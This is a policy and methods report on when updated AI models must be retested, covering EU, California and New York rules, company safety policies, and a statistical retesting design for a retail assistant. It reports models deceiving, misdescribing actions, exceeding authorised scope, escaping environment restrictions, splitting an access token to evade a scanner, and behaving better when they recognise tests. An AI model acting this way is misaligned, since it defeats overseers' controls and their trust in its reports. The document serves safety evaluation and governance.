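- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
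- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

If the company is changing the model deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

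The Code can require a reassessment even when the model's weights have not changed, such as when the developer gives the model a new tool or when another company's similar model is involved in an incident. But the duty depends on how the developer interprets "materially". OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic to be subtle. A company that made the same mistake under the Code could decide in good faith that its report needed no update.

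A deadline partly makes up for this. For its most capable models on the market, a company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

### When a model counts as similarly safe

The "similarly safe or safer" rule is the Code's closest equivalent to a reduced test program. A company compares its model with a reference model, one systemic risk at a time. The reference model must have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the AI Office, unless it was already on the market when the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

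Samwald and colleagues then set three conditions for the new model. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm in question. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Finally, there must be no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

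If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not have to give independent evaluators free access to it for that risk. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, the company can also claim an exemption from the rule that outsiders must help test the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that such models may not need a published summary.

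High scores count against a model here, because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. As with the composites test, a smaller sample would make passing easier, because it widens the margin of error. Suppose both models score about 50% on a benchmark of 100 questions, with independent errors. The 95% margin on the difference is about 14 points, so a company that treated any smaller rise as sampling error could dismiss a rise of 10. With 1,000 questions the margin is about 4 points, and the same rise would be clear evidence of a change. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, which should keep a small sample from making passing easier, but it gives no figure or formula for that margin.

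The third condition is a useful protection because it stops a company from relying on equal benchmark scores when it knows that the new model is, for example, easier to jailbreak. But it applies only to known differences, and the company may have done little testing that could reveal others.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build products by fine-tuning somebody else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is part of a broader test. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission considers case by case whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities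 or systemic risk, and generally presumes that it does above one third.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields gives this as one third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties. For other models above the threshold, the company's duties cover only the modification.

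This threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any further training by the original developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing power it uses. The developer's duty to reassess the model comes instead from the rules on model reports.

One third of the original training compute is a very high threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights takes about as much computing power per token as the original training, so if a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to fine-tune it on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed much of the added safety training from two versions of a Llama 3 model. If each example had 200 tokens, that would be 20,000 tokens in total, 250 million times fewer than the threshold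 requires.

The Commission has a good reason for setting a high threshold, since otherwise thousands of small companies would take on duties meant for the developers of the largest models. The threshold determines who is legally a provider, but it is a poor guide to whether a modified model needs retesting. Below it, there may be no one with a duty under the general-purpose rules to test the modified version. The Code helps by requiring the original developer's safeguards to be robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, but the developer has to assess those safeguards before it knows what others will train the model to do.

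### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

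The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. A developer could base the threshold on computing power, benchmark scores or observed behaviour. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, so a precise definition carries more legal risk than a vague one.

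Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's approach. Both laws apply only to developers that themselves use computing power on that scale, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model falls outside them.

Neither law requires a developer to repeat a particular test after an update. The laws mainly let outsiders compare what a company published about the old version with what it publishes about the new one, but only if the company decides the change was substantial.

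### What the companies' own policies require

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set numerical triggers for retesting. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment if a model was at least four times ahead in "effective compute" in risky areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance as the amount of extra training that would have produced it, so the first trigger was based on measured capability rather than the compute actually used.

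The comparison was always with the last comprehensively assessed model, so three successive updates of 1.6 times each would compound to 4.1 times and set off the trigger, although none would do so alone. A fixed baseline protects composites from a series of small losses in the same way.

Version 3 replaced these triggers in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering several models every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also explain how the new model affects the report's conclusions. The schedule is still a form of time trigger, but the capability trigger now depends on a judgement instead of a number.

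OpenAI and Google DeepMind also rely on judgement. The table lists the main rules in version 3 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | What calls for a new assessment | Can it reuse earlier results? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A regular Risk Report; a significantly more capable model | Yes, by explaining what the new model changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
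| OpenAI | A new frontier model; an unexpectedly large gain in capability from a small update; new deployment conditions that make the earlier report inapplicable | Yes, while the earlier report still reasonably applies | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Yes, for versions without such gains | Internal governance bodies |

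In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions is a useful addition, because a model can become riskier when the company lets customers fine-tune it or releases the weights. But OpenAI reviews a small update only if the gain in capability is unexpectedly large, and it needs some test results to know that. OpenAI also reuses results between versions released together. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately from GPT-5.5, which uses the same underlying model, only where it thought the difference mattered.

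Small changes in wording can alter what a trigger covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment to report on sabotage risk as applying to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", the wording of the original commitment. Under the corrected wording, one could argue that a small model that outperforms Opus 4.5 is exempt because it is no longer at the frontier.

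### Using a stronger model as the reference

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic released three models that it judged no more capable overall than ones it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not push capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Anthropic therefore wrote no new Risk Report and skipped much of the manual testing. He considers this broadly reasonable for weapons risks, though he would have liked the company to stay in the habit of testing.

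He also warns that a company could keep a strong model from the public because it is too dangerous, then release a slightly weaker one without precautions on the grounds that the stronger model exists. He doesn't think Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8. The argument would work only if the reference model had been found acceptable for release to the same users with the same safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model is less capable than the company's larger models but poses a higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models. The risk was still very low, but under a rule based only on whether the model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would have had no reason to look for the increase.

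Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, which the company had found to pose very low alignment risk. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that a model with roughly the same abilities should fall on the same side of a threshold, provided somebody has confirmed that half the price and a higher speed don't change the result. He also notes that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. A model can therefore be weaker overall than its reference but stronger in an area the assessment covers.

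### Claude Opus 5.5: what Anthropic measured and what it carried over

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports many new tests, but several of its conclusions also depend on earlier models. The table separates the new tests from the reliance on earlier models. CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for the ability to help make new ones.

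| Area | Newly measured on Opus 5.5 | Taken from, or judged against, earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A range of evaluations | Not CB-2, partly because results differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and several of that model's weaknesses remained; same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| AI research | Capability tests; internal measures of the pace of development; outside testing | Capability placed at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1 |
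| Misalignment | An automated audit of behaviour and other alignment tests | Overall risk rated "low", as in the August Risk Report |
| Cyberattacks | Internal evaluation suite; attempts to get round the safeguards | Safeguards enforce the same policy as for Opus 5 |
| Harmful requests | Single questions, longer conversations and tasks with tools | Opus 5 used mainly for comparison |

Anthropic retested ordinary safety behaviour instead of assuming it would carry over, and found changes in both directions. In long conversations, Opus 5.5's safety improved on the topic of biological weapons but declined on surveillance and influence operations. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests in tool-use tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the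 best score of any so far on the automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A developer who repeated only the audit would have found an improvement and missed the declines.

The rating for misalignment depends more on inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, so it could not include the final test results for Opus 5.5, which was released in late September. Part of its argument is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. To extend the rating to Opus 5.5, Anthropic had to judge that nothing in the new tests undermined the earlier argument. This is a reasonable way to use a safety case, but the new tests are evidence only against problems they could have found.

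Anthropic had recently raised its alignment risk rating from very low, for Fable 5, to "low". Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic reassessed the risk because of new information about how its models behave, which a trigger based on compute or benchmark scores would not have detected.

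Outside testing was narrower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of API access. METR did not check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the findings as consistent with its own conclusion on AI research, which is a more limited endorsement than "tested by external evaluators" might suggest.

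Comparing each model with a recent one also lets modest differences add up. The CB-2 threshold should prevent this because it describes a fixed ability, but Anthropic revised its definition in 2026. According to thezvi, the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people trying to make such weapons, and now covers models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He considers the new threshold harder to reach and objects to Anthropic calling the change a clarification. A model that stays below the new threshold may still have crossed the old one.

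By November, Anthropic was applying a similar method to a frontier model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5.2 the world's most powerful model and describes its alignment risk section as a "delta", an account of what has changed since the earlier assessment. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic could point to a stronger model it had already assessed. It can't do that for the strongest model, so the assessment depends more on the new evidence.

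### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

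GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a conflict between making a model more persistent and preventing unsafe or unauthorised actions. When a persistent model is blocked, it may be more likely to look for a way around the restriction. If the greater persistence and the unsafe behaviour do have a common cause, testing persistence alone would have made the update look like a success.

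The decision fits the policy OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, under which problems such as deception can block a launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

The strength of the evidence is unclear because the accounts by Rai, Mint and NDTV Profit contain no scores, sample sizes or pass marks. Readers can't tell whether Astra was far worse than its predecessor or only slightly worse on a test where the older model was already close to the limit. The accounts also rely largely on OpenAI's description.

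Mint reported that OpenAI was focusing on safety and alignment before releasing Astra or later models, and expected an update around the company's developer conference on 29 September or afterwards. None of the three accounts gives a new release date for Astra or states whether OpenAI will retrain it. OpenAI had also stopped most training and tool use with its most powerful models after an agent got round restrictions on internet access on 20 September, but it said a model other than Astra was responsible.

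### What each trigger would catch

These rules and policies use four main kinds of trigger, sometimes in combination.

| Trigger | Where it appears | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The EU's one-third rule | Small harmful updates; new prompts, tools and server settings |
| Measured capability | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | New habits in a model that is no more capable |
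| Elapsed time | Risk Reports; six-monthly reports under the EU Code | Anything released between two dates |
| Changed behaviour | The EU Code's rules on tendencies and similar models; OpenAI's decision on Astra | Behaviour that nobody tests |

The computing power used in training is easy to record and hard to dispute, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. That makes it useful in a law, because companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. It fails as a guide to testing for the same reasons that other measures of an update's size do. It also misses changes to a system prompt, which use no training compute.

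There is a better case for using capability as the trigger for retesting. A model that lacks the ability to help an expert design a new pathogen can't do so however badly it behaves, so if its ability is clearly below that of a model already found acceptable, repeating every weapons test adds little. The argument is much weaker for deception, sycophancy or overstepping instructions, which can get worse while ability stays level. A capability trigger also works only if the tests can still measure differences, and two models with near-perfect scores may differ greatly on harder tasks. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests have become so easy for its models that the company has to rely on general impressions.

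Testing at fixed intervals doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, so it can catch small updates that add up, new ways of getting round safeguards, and updates wrongly classed as minor. But models can change several times between deadlines. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 within 117 days, so one six-month interval could have contained all four releases. A time limit therefore works better as a backstop than as the only reason to test.

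Changed behaviour is the trigger closest to what a safety case depends on, and it was the reason OpenAI gave for stopping Astra. It also takes the most work to apply, because a company has to run tests to find out whether it needs to run more. The company can't test for every possible change, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in GPT-4o. Even when it does measure a behaviour, someone must decide how much worse is too much. OpenAI has applied such a limit to Astra, but until it publishes the limit and the scores, outsiders can't judge whether a repaired version passed because it improved or because the company relaxed the limit.

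## What would a reduced test program for an updated model look like?

Laws and company policies mostly determine when a developer must reassess a model, and leave the developer to choose the tests. The program below is one proposal for choosing them, not an established procedure. It combines ideas from composites equivalency with published work on maintaining safety cases, and its limits are illustrative.

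Suppose an online electronics retailer runs a customer-service assistant. The retailer bought a language model, fine-tuned it on past conversations and gave it tools to look up orders and issue refunds. Before launch, the retailer ran a full test program on the assistant and wrote a safety case. The retailer has since changed its returns policy and wants to fine-tune the assistant on 3,000 new conversations without repeating the whole program.

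### Recording the baseline and classifying the change

The retailer first needs an exact record of what it tested. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) says that the record for a factory robot's vision system should contain the deployed system (including the software that handles its inputs and outputs), the safety case, and the test result or document behind each piece of evidence. For the assistant, the system includes the weights, system prompt, tools, filters and serving stack. The retailer should also keep the old version in working order, because the easiest way to compare the two versions is to run the same prompts through both.

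The scoring software belongs in the record too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when the model's text stayed the same and only the filter that extracts the final answer changed.

The proposal then sorts changes into three classes:

- **Class 1:** nothing that affects the answers should have changed, as when the assistant moves to another server of the same type. An identity test is enough.
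- **Class 2:** the weights or system prompt change, but the underlying model, tools, users and purpose stay the same. The reduced program applies.
- **Class 3:** the assistant gets a new underlying model, a new tool, a new kind of user or a new purpose. The retailer must repeat the full program.

The new fine-tuning is Class 2. The number of training examples doesn't affect the class, because it is a poor predictor of side effects. Test results can raise a change's class but never lower it.

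### Which safety claims does the update affect?

Safety engineers answer this question with change impact analysis. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, describe a method that starts from a diagram linking each claim to the evidence and smaller claims that support it. When something changes, engineers mark the evidence the change puts in doubt, trace upwards to every claim that relies on that evidence, and repair the argument from the top down.

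Their example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in a timing test was 2.4 seconds. If engineers later find a fault in the analysis tool, they can no longer rely on the analysis, but the timing test still supports the claim with a margin of 2.6 seconds. They can rerun the analysis once the tool is fixed.

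The tracing deliberately flags everything the change might affect, and an engineer decides which flags to dismiss. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for each "no-impact" decision, because a wrong decision can hide the full consequences of a change. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a related method that marks each part of a safety case for revision, rechecking or reuse. The table applies those marks to the assistant.

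| Claim | What supports it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot refund more than $200 without a person's approval | Ordinary software outside the model | Reuse |
| It cannot open another customer's orders | Access controls outside the model | Reuse |
| It passes reports of dangerous products to a person | Tests of the model | Recheck |
| It refuses harmful requests | Tests of the model and filters | Recheck |
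| It gives no dangerous help with hacking | Capability tests | Recheck |
| It explains the returns policy correctly | Tests based on the old policy | Revise |
| It behaves in tests as it does with customers | Realistic tests and monitoring | Recheck |

An engineer can dismiss a flag when she understands how the parts of a system depend on one another. Nobody understands a language model's weights that well, so a change to them puts every claim about the model's behaviour in doubt. Only claims that depend on software outside the model can carry over without new tests. This is a good reason to enforce the refund limit in ordinary software rather than rely on the model to respect it.

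*The missing link* (2021) describes a more favourable case, the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. Its task determines the structure of the safety case, so engineers who retrain it mainly have to recheck its measured performance. A customer-service assistant has a less definite task, because customers can type anything. The retailer can still reuse the original analysis of what could go wrong, the test methods, the limits and much of the argument, and this reuse accounts for most of the work it saves.

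The last row of the table is easy to overlook. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim that the model's behaviour in evaluations represents its behaviour in deployment. It also claims that the test requests represent what users will ask, and that the red team (the people trying to get past the safeguards) is more competent than the novices it stands in for. An update can undermine claims like these without changing any scores.

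### Setting limits in the right direction

Which direction is harmful depends on what the test measures. Safeguards must not weaken, and dangerous capabilities must not rise.

| Measure | Harmful direction | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous products not passed to a person | Up | Baseline + 0.5 points |
| Harmful requests answered | Up | Baseline + 0.5 points |
| Hacking tasks completed | Up | Baseline + 3 points |
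| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | Up | Baseline + 1 point |
| Questions about the new returns policy answered correctly | Down | 98% correct |

For the first four measures, the retailer runs a non-inferiority test, in which the upper 95% confidence bound on the increase over the baseline must stay below the limit. To prevent drift, the baseline is always the version that went through the full program. The last measure needs a fixed limit because the old version was trained on a different returns policy.

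A lower hacking score may mean that a tool broke or that the testers put less effort into getting the model to do its best. So the retailer should give both versions the same tools, time and number of attempts, and investigate a large drop as well as a rise.

The limits should be set before anyone sees the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed models are non-inferior, using a 3-point margin chosen after the data were seen. At two of the three model sizes for which it gives results, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, so a slightly wider margin would have turned a failure into a pass. The paper discloses that the margin was chosen afterwards, which is better than usual. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

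### How many prompts does the comparison need?

Take the first measure. The retailer writes prompts in which a customer mentions a hazard, such as a battery that is getting hot, and the old version fails to alert a person 1% of the time. The margin is 0.5 points. The retailer accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and wants an unchanged version to pass 80% of the time. Singh gives the standard approximation, which he uses for two-sided equivalence. In its one-sided form it gives

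$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,v}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $v$ measures the scatter. If each version gets its own set of prompts, $v = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate:

$$n = \frac{6.183 \times 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}900 \text{ prompts for each version}$$

If both versions get the same prompts, only discordant results matter, meaning prompts on which one version fails and the other doesn't. Suppose these make up 0.6% of the total, half in each direction. Then $v = 0.006$:

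$$n = \frac{6.183 \times 0.006}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500 \text{ prompts, given to both versions}$$

The saving comes from failures the versions share. If their failures were unrelated, about 2% of results would be discordant, and using the same prompts would save nothing. The factor of 3.3 here is somewhat higher than the median gain of 2.15 that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found across 40 pairs of models.

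The approximation works poorly when failures are this rare. With the formula's exact figure of 1,484 prompts, the expected number of discordant results is only about nine, and the simple test estimates the scatter from those few results. If the new version produces very few new failures by luck, the test also underestimates the uncertainty and so overstates the evidence in the new version's favour.

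We can check this by adding up the probabilities of all the possible counts. An unchanged version passes 81% of the time, as intended. But a version that is the full 0.5 points worse passes 7% of the time if it fixes old failures on 0.3% of prompts and adds new ones on 0.8%. If it fixes none and adds new failures on 0.5%, it passes 14% of the time, nearly three times the error rate the retailer accepted.

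A score test corrects this by calculating the scatter as though the new version were worse by the full margin. By the same exact calculation, with 1,900 shared prompts, an unchanged version has an 82% chance of passing, and one that is worse by the full margin has a 4% to 5% chance under both patterns of failure. Separate samples need a smaller correction because each contains about 50 failures.

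| Design | Simple formula | Score test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, 1% failure rate | 4,897 per version | About 5,100 per version |
| Same prompts, 0.6% discordant | 1,484 | About 1,900 |
| Same prompts, 1.2% discordant | 2,968 | About 3,300 |
| Same prompts, 0.6% discordant, margin of 0.25 points | 5,936 | About 6,500 |

The 0.6% figure is an assumption and is probably too low, because language models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. The retailer can get a rough lower estimate of the discordance by running the old version twice on a few thousand prompts. If the two runs differ on 1.2% of them, 1,900 prompts will not be enough.

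The calculation also treats the prompts as independent. If the retailer writes 190 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, failures will tend to cluster by scenario. With a correlation of 0.2 within each scenario, it would need 2.8 times as many prompts, or about 5,300. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for comparing two models on such grouped data. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes repeated answers in its sample-size formula. But repeated answers only average out the randomness in the model's responses, and can't replace a wider variety of prompts.

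The 80% chance of passing assumes the update changes nothing on average. A version that is really 0.1 points worse, well within the margin, would pass only about 60% of the time with 1,900 prompts. The retailer also tests several measures, and an unchanged version with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising that 33% to 90% would take about 3,900 prompts for this test alone.

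### Running both versions and deciding

The retailer runs the old and new versions on the same servers over the same period, in random order, and hides which version produced each answer from the people or software scoring it. The retailer should not drop a prompt when one version times out, because time-outs may be most common on the hardest prompts. It can count a time-out as a failure or use a method designed for incomplete pairs, such as the one in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025). After the tests, it releases the exact file it tested.

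Suppose the old version fails on 19 of the 1,900 hazard prompts. The new version fixes five of those failures and introduces seven new ones, so it fails on 21, which passes the score test. With eight new failures instead of seven, it would not pass, although its failure rate would be only 0.16 percentage points above the baseline.

The retailer then reads the seven new failures. If they have nothing in common, the result stands. If five of them involve customers who say they have already thrown the faulty battery away, the update has probably taught the assistant to treat such cases as closed. The average has barely changed, but the retailer has found a specific fault that may affect many of its customers. It should correct the training data and test the new version again on fresh prompts.

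The proposal allows four decisions:

- **Pass:** every measure is within its limit, and nobody has found a pattern in the new failures.
- **Fail:** the data show that a measure is worse by more than its margin, or a failure has a known cause that the retailer must correct.
- **Inconclusive:** the measured change is small, but the upper bound exceeds the limit. The retailer may add prompts once, under a rule it wrote in advance that keeps the overall error at 5%.
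- **Unexplained:** something has changed and nobody knows why. The update moves to Class 3.

### Monitoring after release

A dynamic safety case is linked to measurements from the system in use. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) attributes the idea to Denney, Pai and Habli, and notes that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, requires safety performance indicators to detect possible violations of safety claims. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) define an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated amount of use. One of their examples, for an aircraft that taxis itself, is no more than one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations.

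Such indicators can help catch what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Operators relax a safeguard to get better performance, no accident follows, and they relax another. The system appears safe while its risk rises above the approved level. The retailer could drift the same way if it raised the refund limit every time customers complained about delays.

Its indicators might include confirmed hazard reports that never reached a person, refunds that staff later reversed, and complaints that the assistant gave false information. Each needs a threshold and a response, such as an investigation or an immediate return to the old version. Published frameworks can be vague about thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that safety cases may be updated "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail on what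 would make an update necessary.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications remain scarce. The method gives the retailer a sensible way to organise its evidence, but it has no track record to show how often it would catch a harmful update to a language model.

### No list of tests is complete

Engineers know roughly what loads a composite part must carry, in what conditions and for how long. There is no comparable list of requirements for a language model, so a customer-service assistant could develop habits that nobody thought to test for, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o. It might start blaming customers for faults or promising repairs that the company doesn't offer.

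OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious case. During limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its environment and then posted the results on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

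OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, then replayed some of the original situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI's own account is the source for this and gives no detection rates, but it illustrates why early use should be limited and easy to stop.

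The proposed program therefore keeps a broad set of tests that have no obvious connection to the update. These can be small, perhaps 100 prompts on each of 30 subjects, because they are meant to find large unexpected changes, not to establish non-inferiority. People should also hold open-ended conversations with both versions and report anything that feels different, even if they can't measure it.

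The retailer would then release the new version in stages. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends considering a phased roll-out because the full impact of a change to a machine-learning component may be hard to determine. If 1% of customers get the new version at first, the retailer can compare their conversations with those of similar customers using the old one. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 conversations. Reviewers still have to recognise it, and an irritating habit is harder to spot than a wrong refund. The retailer should not decide on customer ratings alone, since people may like an assistant that refunds too easily.

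Broad tests and staged release raise the chance of finding an unknown fault while few people are exposed to it, but they can't establish that none exists.

### Attackers adapt

A failure rate on a fixed list of prompts describes ordinary use better than it describes an attack. Even if the assistant answers only 1% of harmful test requests, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works, then share the wording. The old list may also favour the new version, because developers often train against known attacks. The new version may block those attacks but have new weaknesses.

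Clymer and colleagues measure how much time red-team members spend getting past the safeguards, and use the results to model how far that effort would deter misuse. In their example safety case, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, and may include outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them. The developer must respond before the estimated risk passes a threshold. They assume a correction could take a month, so the developer must also forecast the risk a month ahead.

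The retailer could give the same testers equal time to attack each version of the assistant, in random order, and compare how long they take to succeed. It would learn more from this than from replaying old attacks, but with ten testers it could detect only a large difference. It should also write new test items for each update, give them to both versions and keep them from the people who prepare the training data. This avoids most of the danger of reusing a test set, and a retailer can write new prompts in a few days.

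If a system outside the model enforces the refund limit, an attacker gains little by persuading the model to ignore it. For the most serious harms, such external controls are a better defence than a small difference in refusal rates.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too favourable. Comparing the original and updated versions on the same test cancels out this error only if both recognise the test equally often and react to it in the same way.

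Let $a$ be the share of test prompts that a model recognises, $f_r$ its failure rate on those and $f_u$ its failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is

$$F = a f_r + (1-a) f_u$$

The retailer mostly cares about $f_u$, because real customers are not running tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a large change in $a$ between two commercial models. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

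Suppose the retailer's two versions differed by that much, and neither ever failed on a prompt it recognised. If the old version failed on 1% of the test prompts, its failure rate on unrecognised prompts would be 1%/0.875, or 1.14%. If the new version also failed on 1%, its rate on unrecognised prompts would be 1%/0.545, or 1.83%. The real failure rate would have risen by 0.69 points, more than the margin, but the test would show no change. This is an extreme example, because recognition probably doesn't eliminate failures, but no number of extra prompts would correct the error.

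Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by looking for statements about it in the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. Opus 4.6 identified more evaluations than Opus 4.5 when asked, but it mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% versus 11.0%). A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

Measurements also vary greatly with the model and the test:

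- Donnelly and colleagues cite 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models, when asked, could tell evaluation transcripts from real ones well above chance.
- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 responses from each of six open models on a test of honesty. Explicit awareness appeared in at most 0.2% of any model's responses.
- *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that it did not express in 6.5% of turns in a behavioural audit. The model expressed awareness in 1.1%.
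- Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, although Sonnet 5 also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures.

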